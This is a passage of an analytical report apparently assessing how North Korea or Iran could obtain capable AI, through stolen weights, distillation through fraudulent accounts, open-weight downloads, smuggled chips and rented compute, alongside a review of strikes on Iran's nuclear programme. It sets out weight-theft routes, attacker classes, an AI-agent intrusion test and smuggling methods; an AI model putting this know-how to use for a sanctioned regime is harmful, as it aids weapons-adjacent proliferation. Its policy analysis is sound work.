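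The argument for striking Iran was that a government that waited for proof of a bomb could wait too long. With uranium enriched to 60% and working centrifuges, Iran could have made weapon-grade material within weeks, then assembled a weapon in a workshop that might go undetected. Israel also said in June 2025 that Iran had secretly begun work on the weapon itself, though American intelligence agencies had told Congress that March that Iran was not building one. The 2026 war also had aims beyond the nuclear programme, since Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

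Iran says its programme is peaceful and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitles it to enrich uranium. It also complains that the attackers bombed sites under IAEA inspection and that the agency has not condemned them. Few states without nuclear weapons have needed uranium enriched to 60%, so the civilian explanation is weak. But Iran could also have stockpiled it to bargain with, or to keep the option of building a weapon later.

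The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, which supports Iran's denial that it was building a bomb. The agency had access to all the declared nuclear sites until the bombing began, so its statement is some evidence about that period, but it does not show what Iran has done since.

### What may survive

The largest uncertainty is the uranium enriched to 60%, about 440 kg before the strikes. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The article cites an Institute for Science and International Security estimate that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan. As much as 80 kg could be at Fordow, and the rest at Natanz. The Isfahan share would be more than six of the IAEA's significant quantities. It is also larger than the IAEA head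 Grossi's March figure, which put almost half of the stockpile there.

American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the material at Isfahan through a narrow opening. Satellites and other sensors monitor the site constantly, so a large excavation would be risky, but moving a few cylinders would be much easier to conceal.

Another uncertainty is the state of an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear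 material. The plant could be an empty hall, a wreck or a working facility. Even a small working plant would matter, because the uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment for use in a weapon.

Iran has let inspectors visit the Bushehr power station but not the bombed sites. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports the government's argument that nobody can expect normal inspections while attacks continue. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that the deputy foreign minister also suggested that inspectors might help the United States measure how well its bombs had worked. A government would keep inspectors out if it feared more bombing or if it were hiding a weapons project, so their absence is poor evidence of either.

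In June the agency's board demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Grossi told the board in September that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern", The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported. By mid-November there was still no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb.

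### The war and the talks

The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 8 April 2026, though a dispute over shipping continued. Pakistan and Qatar then mediated. *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qatari negotiators were stuck on the tarmac in Tehran on 11 June while American and Iranian forces exchanged fire. Qatar's ruler persuaded Trump to cancel a further attack, and the two governments signed a memorandum about a week later.

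The memorandum required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium. The United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently, according to the draft that officials read to the Associated Press (*US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Iran said the draft also committed it not to produce or acquire nuclear weapons. The parties gave themselves 60 days to settle the details. In July Iranian forces attacked ships in the strait, and the United States resumed its strikes and its blockade. The deadline passed on 17 August without a final agreement.

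*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that the two governments were quietly negotiating in November. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, denied this. He also said that Iran would not let "even a single particle" of enriched material leave the country, according to Reuters' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had asked in October for a "meaningful" cut in Iran's capacity to enrich. These demands leave room for a compromise in which Iran dilutes the uranium at home, as the memorandum allowed.

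By early December there was still no settlement. The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day a naval commander said the strait remained closed and threatened to sink American ships. A day later, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted Araghchi as saying Iran was ready for either diplomacy or war. He wanted Washington to meet seven demands, including an end to the blockade and payment for war damage, or at least take steps that would build trust.

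China and Russia were friendly to Iran but did not shelter it in Narang's sense. Both have warned against renewed military action, according to The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026), but neither has fought for Iran. The partnership treaty Russia signed with Iran in January 2025 contains no promise of mutual defence, unlike its 2024 treaty with North Korea.

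### Stopped or delayed

These events may show that force can stop a programme even after it has mastered the technology. Iran was probably weeks from having weapon-grade uranium in June 2025. Almost eighteen months later it has no known working enrichment plant and is not known to have built a weapon. Syria is not known to have tried again after 2007 either.

On the other reading, force only delays a programme and makes the rulers want a bomb more. Iraq is the usual example. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned a hesitant effort into a secret and better-funded weapons project. Iran also tended to escalate after attacks.

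| Attack on Iran's programme | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| November 2020: killing of Fakhrizadeh | Parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and less access for inspectors |
| April 2021: sabotage at Natanz | Announced enrichment to 60% within days |
| June 2025: Israeli and American bombing | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
| February 2026: start of the second war | Closed the Strait of Hormuz; clerics later called for a review of treaty membership |

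The order of events does not prove that each attack caused the next step, because Iran was also responding to American sanctions, and higher enrichment gave it something to trade. But the pattern makes it hard to argue that the attacks weakened Iran's will. The attacks also did not make a bomb inevitable, since Iran was still willing in June 2026 to promise not to build one.

Syria probably differs from Iran because it had bought much of its capability. North Korean specialists helped it, and it is not known to have had many people who could build another reactor without help. Iran makes its own centrifuges. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, said Iran's capability was "largely still there", ynet reported. A state that knows how to replace bombed halls and machines can start again, perhaps deeper underground.

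Force has therefore delayed Iran's programme, but Iran's opponents may have to keep using it to maintain the delay. The second campaign began only eight months after the first ended. By November 2026 the Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion or more, close to one estimate of what Iran's whole nuclear programme had cost. Because of the bombing, inspectors also know much less about the uranium than they did before. If Iran recovers even part of that stock and has a small undiscovered enrichment plant, the remaining delay could be short.

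## Stolen, copied and published AI models

North Korea and Iran needed years without being attacked to build reactors and centrifuge plants. A regime that wants a capable AI model may be able to skip that stage, because companies elsewhere have already trained one. It could steal a model's weights, copy some of a model's abilities by questioning it, or download weights that a developer has published. If any of these works, the part of premise 3 about models is true, even if the regime has difficulty getting chips and staff.

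### Weights compared with centrifuge drawings

Centrifuge drawings and model weights are both easy to copy, but the drawings leave a thief with far more work to do. Iran took about 19 years to get from centrifuge drawings to a full cascade. Weights are a finished product, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things that a thief needs: enough compute to run the model, and its architecture, which is the design of the network that the weights fit into. Many employees have to know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.

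A regime that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The regime also needs less tacit knowledge, because the weights already contain much of what the company's engineers learned by trial and error. Running a very large model across many chips still takes skill, but the regime's engineers can practise on published models.

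Training methods resemble centrifuge drawings more closely than weights do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. But a good method improves every model its owner trains afterwards, much as one centrifuge design let Iran build thousands of machines. A thief who can't use the method could sell it to someone who can, and North Korea, which has spent decades selling missile technology, would probably consider doing so.

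Weights also age in a way that nuclear technology does not. A centrifuge of 1970s design still enriches uranium, and Iran's stock of 60% uranium will be just as usable in ten years. A stolen model keeps its abilities too, but its rivals improve. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods have been making each unit of compute go about three times as far every year, and developers have been using about five times as much compute each year to train their largest models. Multiplied together:

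3 × 5 = 15

At that pace, new models a year from now would be trained on the equivalent of 15 times as much compute as a model stolen today. They would be less than 15 times as capable, because ability rises much more slowly than compute. But a regime that relied on stolen models to stay near the frontier would have to keep stealing newer ones.

### Who could steal them

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to gain access to a company's model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they could put into a single operation.

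| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days | $1,000 | Amateurs |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies; also insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
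| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each class has a matching security level, so a company at level 3 can probably stop attackers in class 3. In 2024 RAND said no company could yet reach level 5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would stop anybody, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states.

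The definitions name no countries, so placing North Korea and Iran takes some guesswork. North Korea probably belongs in class 4. Its hackers have robbed well-funded companies after long preparation, and RAND cites an allegation that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, which comes from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings. Even the lower figure would pay for 40 operations at the class 4 limit of $10 million each. The theft of more than $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 may alone have covered a class 5 budget, but class 5 attackers also have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access built up over decades, which money cannot buy quickly. Iran's intelligence services probably also reach class 4, but nearer the bottom, since their known thefts from engineering companies were less ambitious.

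North Korea has an unusual advantage in that it gets programmers hired abroad under false names. The RAND experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger, and AI companies' suppliers also hire remote programmers.

Stealing weights is harder than stealing cryptocurrency in one respect. A thief needs only a short secret key to move a fortune in coins, whereas the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. Here is how long one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) would take to leave a company's network at two speeds chosen for illustration:

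At 100 megabits per second: 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

RAND therefore recommended that companies at level 4 and above use hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. Some of its experts considered this an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect customers, while others said it would fail and interfere with legitimate use. A limit would also not protect a second copy of the weights kept somewhere less secure.

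### What the companies have reported

Weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Early the next year the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came through people the developer had chosen to share the weights with, so neither is strong evidence of how well a company can keep out a state.

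Companies have since tightened their security, but not to the highest level. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, introduced protections that it said were meant to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies. The protections did not cover state hackers who targeted the company specifically, so they corresponded roughly to RAND's level 3. A year later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already be taking the basic precautions. They expected the top two levels to change how a company works, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

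On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an engineer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. In November the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that he had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

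A microphone could have captured a training method, but not a model's weights. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to explain in conversation. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who give away too much in conversation or in conference talks. If prosecutors are right about the device, it was better suited to stealing a training method, the AI equivalent of drawings, than a working model.

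The other incident began as a test by Cathedral, a security start-up only months old. Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through software from outside suppliers. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the start-up had never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security.

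Neither company reported that anyone had taken weights. The Anthropic case is slightly reassuring about the security of weights because, by the company's account, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The speed of the intrusion is more troubling. RAND ranked attackers by staff and money, but if AI agents can do much of the work, a small team could perform like one in a higher class. An unnamed American official told the Washington Post that China might not be far behind Cathedral. North Korea could use such agents too, although defenders also have them. OpenAI said its own models had helped to trace the recording device.

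Using a model without permission is different from having its weights. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected users because it was so good at finding security flaws. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed guessed from this that China already had access too. An intruder who can only send questions to a model loses access when the company closes the account, but the company cannot switch off a copy of the weights running on someone else's machines.

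There is no public evidence that North Korea or Iran has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. That does not rule out a theft, because a company may not notice that somebody has copied a file. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and adjusts the weaker model's weights until it gives similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning, mark the weaker model's work or invent practice tasks. Distillation doesn't give the developer the stronger model's weights, and the developer still needs its own model and the chips to train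 it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

American companies object when competitors do this to their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of giving Claude more than 16 million questions or tasks through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to that model within a day.

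In June Anthropic told American senators that Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba, had done the same on a larger scale. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that the accusation covered nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

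The method resembles North Korea's use of front companies. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. In the Alibaba case, accounts averaged about 1,160 exchanges each over roughly two months, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A company therefore has to compare many accounts to detect the copying, just as export officials had to compare orders placed with different manufacturers.

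Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported Anthropic's accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. In September, several US agencies issued a joint warning about distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use.

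Independent researchers were also sceptical when American officials alleged in July that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model this way. Several said there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fortune (2026) noted that it is hard to say where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins.

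Anthropic's evidence that the copying happened is fairly specific. For example, the company says technical records of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though outsiders cannot check those records. Its evidence that the copying explains Chinese progress is much weaker, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the February total. Anthropic also has a stake in the question, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China.

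North Korea has the false identities and middlemen to attempt distillation itself, but it would have to train a model with few good chips, and suppliers could close its accounts at any time. It is more likely to benefit indirectly, because all four accused Chinese companies publish the weights of models they have trained. If the American accusations are right, some abilities copied from Claude are already available to anyone who downloads those models.

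### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI compares the gap in ability in that later period to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

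The gap is wider in hacking skills. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that the most capable open models were four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In the latest measurement, published on 16 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 is the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking skills.

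Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Analysts usually look for when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method in June and found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on the index, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, because outsiders cannot test them.

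The open models are nevertheless good enough for serious work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming and other computer tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. Smaller models are improving quickly too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

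For anything an open model can do, a regime has no reason to steal a closed one. Downloading involves no break-in that could fail or provoke a response. The user can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. A stolen model is worth the trouble only while it is better than the free ones. Suppose that open models lag by six months, and that a thief takes a closed model on the day of its release and needs two months to copy it and get it running:

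6 − 2 = 4 months of advantage

If the model had already been out for four months, the advantage would be gone by the time the hackers had it running. A theft would be more useful if they reached a model before its release, or kept their access and took each new version. Even a few months could matter for finding security flaws, because attackers gain most before defenders find and fix them. Fortune reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws.

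The nearest nuclear precedent for downloading a model is North Korea's plutonium reactor, whose engineers followed a design that Britain had published. But they still had to build the reactor, and North Korea's first nuclear test came 20 years after it started up. A published model can simply be downloaded and run. This part of premise 3 is therefore true, but mostly because regimes can download published models, and neither weapons programme had an equivalent route. It would be true even if North Korea's hackers were much less skilled.

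It also depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, people would still have the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the frontier each month. Theft would then become more valuable, and North Korea's record of hacking would matter much more.

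## Smuggled and rented AI chips

A regime that has downloaded a capable model still needs computers to run it. Neither North Korea nor Iran can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A sanctioned regime would have to either buy them secretly, as both states bought parts for their weapons programmes through front companies, or rent chips located in another country.

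### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds for chips. Exporters need a licence to send a chip above these thresholds to a restricted country. The bureau applied this rule to AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China, and tightened it a year later. It also claims authority over resale, so a dealer in Singapore needs a licence to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer.

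For years, though, exporters could send the same chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. A smuggler needed only a plausible customer there, and the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

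The restrictions on North Korea and Iran are older and much broader. American embargoes cover nearly all goods, and UN Security Council Resolution 2397 bans sales of electronics to North Korea, according to Daily NK, a news site that covers the country. Even consumer graphics cards cannot legally be sold there.

### What prosecutors have found

The largest case involves AI servers, which usually hold eight chips each, built by the American company Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes charges against Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw and two other men. Prosecutors say the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They also allege that a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, and that auditors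 who came to check saw thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse.

Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a US government inspection. One of them, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

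Other cases follow a similar pattern. Most of the details below are still allegations. They come mainly from court records described by the Justice Department, EconoTimes, Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, and Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*.

| Case | Goods involved | Route | Reportedly reached China |
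|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion of servers | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | At least $510 million in about three weeks of 2025 |
| EarthMade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips, including failed exports | False labels and shipping papers | 1,776 chips |
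| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 older chips, plus two blocked orders | Thailand and Malaysia | 400 chips |
| "GPU Partnership" chat group | Orders for 750 and then 500 servers | Thailand, as planned | None |
| Taiwanese indictment, August 2026 | 130 servers | Taiwan | 74 servers |

The sums are far larger than any known payment to the Khan network, but the methods are similar. Janford Realtor had never completed a property deal. In the Texas case, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. Insiders may also have helped. *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (Dent, 2026) reports claims that some of the Taiwanese defendants worked for Nvidia.

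The reported value of a smuggling case can be much higher than the value of the chips that arrived. The owner of Hao Global admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. At $30,000 each, the 1,776 chips that reportedly reached China would be worth about $53 million. A supplier's own checks also stopped the chat group's $170 million first order before anything shipped.

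Malaysia has begun seizing chips itself. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers, worth just over $12 million, being shipped from one Asian country to another. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials suspect a smuggling syndicate but have not named the destination.

Smugglers also deal in components. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and China is short of this memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* retells one smuggler's account to the news site The Information. He says he attaches restricted South Korean memory to cheap processors too weak to need a licence, then ships them together to China. If he has described the rules correctly, the exports may be legal. This is one man's story, but it shows how export controls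 based only on the processor can miss the memory, which is scarcer.

### How many chips get through

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers modelled small purchases through shell companies and large purchases by real cloud companies that act as fronts and send on some of the chips. They took some figures from known cases, guessed the rest, and ran the calculation many times with different guesses. They also found 132 advertisements for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces.

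Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 were equivalent in speed to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the known cases of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on thin evidence. Two companies' alleged dealings account for nearly nine-tenths of the known cases, and Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. CNAS's estimate is only a partly independent check, because Epoch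 AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is about what large-scale smuggling would produce, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains controlled chips. The shipments that C4ADS (2026) could trace individually through Vietnam, India and Malaysia totaled only $13.4 million.

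### Few known cases involving Iran or North Korea

All these cases concern China. No public case shows a large shipment of advanced AI chips reaching North Korea or Iran.

The nearest Iranian case involves networking equipment, which connects computers but does not run AI models. In *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge*, the Justice Department alleges that Jamshid Ghomi, who ran a company in Tehran, smuggled more than 250 tonnes of this equipment into Iran through Dubai between 2014 and 2018. His customers allegedly included Iran's atomic energy organisation and its defence ministry. An eight-chip AI server weighs roughly 140 kg, so 250 tonnes would be about 1,800 servers. Iran could probably transport that many, though the case doesn't show that it could buy them.

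The evidence for North Korea concerns much weaker hardware. A South Korean institute reported in November 2025 that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia gaming cards in work on subjects such as facial recognition, according to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*. The summary calls the card an RTX 2700, probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, released in 2018. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, adds that the institute did not think North Korea had used high-end cards. An RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than a hundred of these cards to hold one of the largest open-weight models.

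The lack of cases is only weak evidence that no better chips have arrived. American investigators have concentrated on China, where the quantities are enormous, and a few hundred chips could easily escape notice. North Korea also would not have to smuggle chips all the way from California, because reselling controlled chips is legal inside China and North Korean trading companies already have staff in Chinese cities. They could buy servers from a local dealer and carry them over the border, where Daily NK says state-approved smugglers already bring in banned electronics.

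### Chips compared with centrifuge parts

Iran bought sample centrifuges and eventually made most of the parts itself. A buyer can't copy an H100 the same way, because making one requires machines that only a few companies in the world can build. Even China struggles, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. North Korea or Iran would have to keep buying for as long as it wanted more chips, so export controls on chips could remain effective for longer than those on centrifuge parts.

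In small quantities, however, chips are much more useful than centrifuges, because a single server can run a large model on the day it arrives, while a centrifuge is useful only alongside many others. The server's owner still needs engineers and spare parts, and Nvidia says it does not support diverted systems, but people all over the world know how to operate these servers.

A small installation is also easy to hide. Servers don't leave traces like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran, and a hundred of them would fit in an ordinary building or a tunnel. A site for training frontier models is harder to hide, because it needs as much electricity as a city and has to get rid of the heat.

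Like stolen weights, chips fall behind much faster than centrifuges do. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Over three years that comes to:

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 16

If a regime bought a share of one quarter's chip output and then lost its supplier, three years later its chips would be equivalent to a share one-sixteenth as large of a new quarter's output. The old chips would still run the same models unless they had broken down.

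### What the chips and electricity would cost

Take an open-weight model with a trillion weights, the size of Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in 2025. Stored at one byte per weight, it fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips:

1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

8 chips × 180 gigabytes of memory = 1,440 gigabytes

The Malaysian seizure suggests a price of about $400,000 per server. In the EarthMade case, 27 servers allegedly cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, but that was in 2023 or 2024. A server of this kind draws about 14 kilowatts at full load. Cooling and other equipment might add 30%, for a total of about 18 kilowatts.

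The cost of running "thousands of copies" of an AI depends on what counts as a copy. One server can work on many tasks at once with the same set of weights. If each server handles 50 tasks, 5,000 AI agents working at the same time need 100 servers, though the number of tasks per server varies with the model and the work.

Developers seldom say how many chips they used to train their newest models. xAI trained Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, at a site with about 200,000 chips, most of them older than the B200. So 200,000 B200s is a low estimate of the number needed to train a frontier model at the end of 2026.

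South Korean estimates put North Korea's electricity output at around 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 2.9 gigawatts. The last column compares each task with that average.

| Task | Servers | Cost of servers | Power | Share of North Korea's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 1 | $400,000 | 18 kW | Less than 0.001% |
| Run 5,000 tasks at once on shared servers | 100 | $40 million | 1.8 MW | 0.06% |
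| Run 5,000 copies on separate servers | 5,000 | $2 billion | 91 MW | 3% |
| Train a frontier model | 25,000 | $10 billion | 455 MW | 16% |

A hundred servers would cost about $40 million, or 1.5% of the roughly $2.7 billion that North Korea might have kept from the Binance theft. Even if smugglers charged five times the normal price, the servers would cost $200 million. Diesel generators could supply the electricity, so the country's frequent power cuts would not matter much.

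On these figures, training a frontier model is out of North Korea's reach. The servers alone would cost nearly four times what remained from the Binance theft, before paying for a building, network equipment, failed experiments and staff. The purchase would also be hard to hide. The 200,000 chips would have the computing power of about 450,000 H100s, more than two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. Running them would take a sixth of North Korea's electricity, and the country already has too little.

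Before the war, Iran generated well over ten times as much electricity as North Korea, so power would limit it less, although it has also had blackouts. But Iran has not stolen on North Korea's scale, so it would have more trouble sparing the money.

The part of premise 3 about chips is therefore probably true if the regime wants to run models, and false for now if it wants to train frontier models. The judgement about running models rests mainly on arithmetic and the Chinese cases. Nobody has shown that North Korea or Iran has assembled the hundred servers.

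### Renting computers abroad

A customer can also use chips over the internet without owning them. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia servers in data centres there, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. Their company had earlier signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware adds that the Malaysian data centre later asked the Chinese company to register a local company to attract less attention.

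At the time, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips this way. The November 2026 rule restricts it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, such as North Korea or Iran. Data centres that already supply such companies on that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

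Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, across one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers

A Chinese customer can therefore rent up to about 95 H100 servers before the new rule applies. That is far too few to train a frontier model, which the rule seems meant to prevent, but more than enough to run one. American sanctions forbid US companies to serve North Korean or Iranian customers at any scale, so those customers would have to hide their identities.

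North Korea has practice at that. In an analysis for 38 North, reported by the trade site DatacenterDynamics, a researcher warned that the country could use shell companies to rent cloud computing for military AI. The analysis accused no provider of having served it. The cost would not be a serious obstacle. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, 800 chips for a year would come to:

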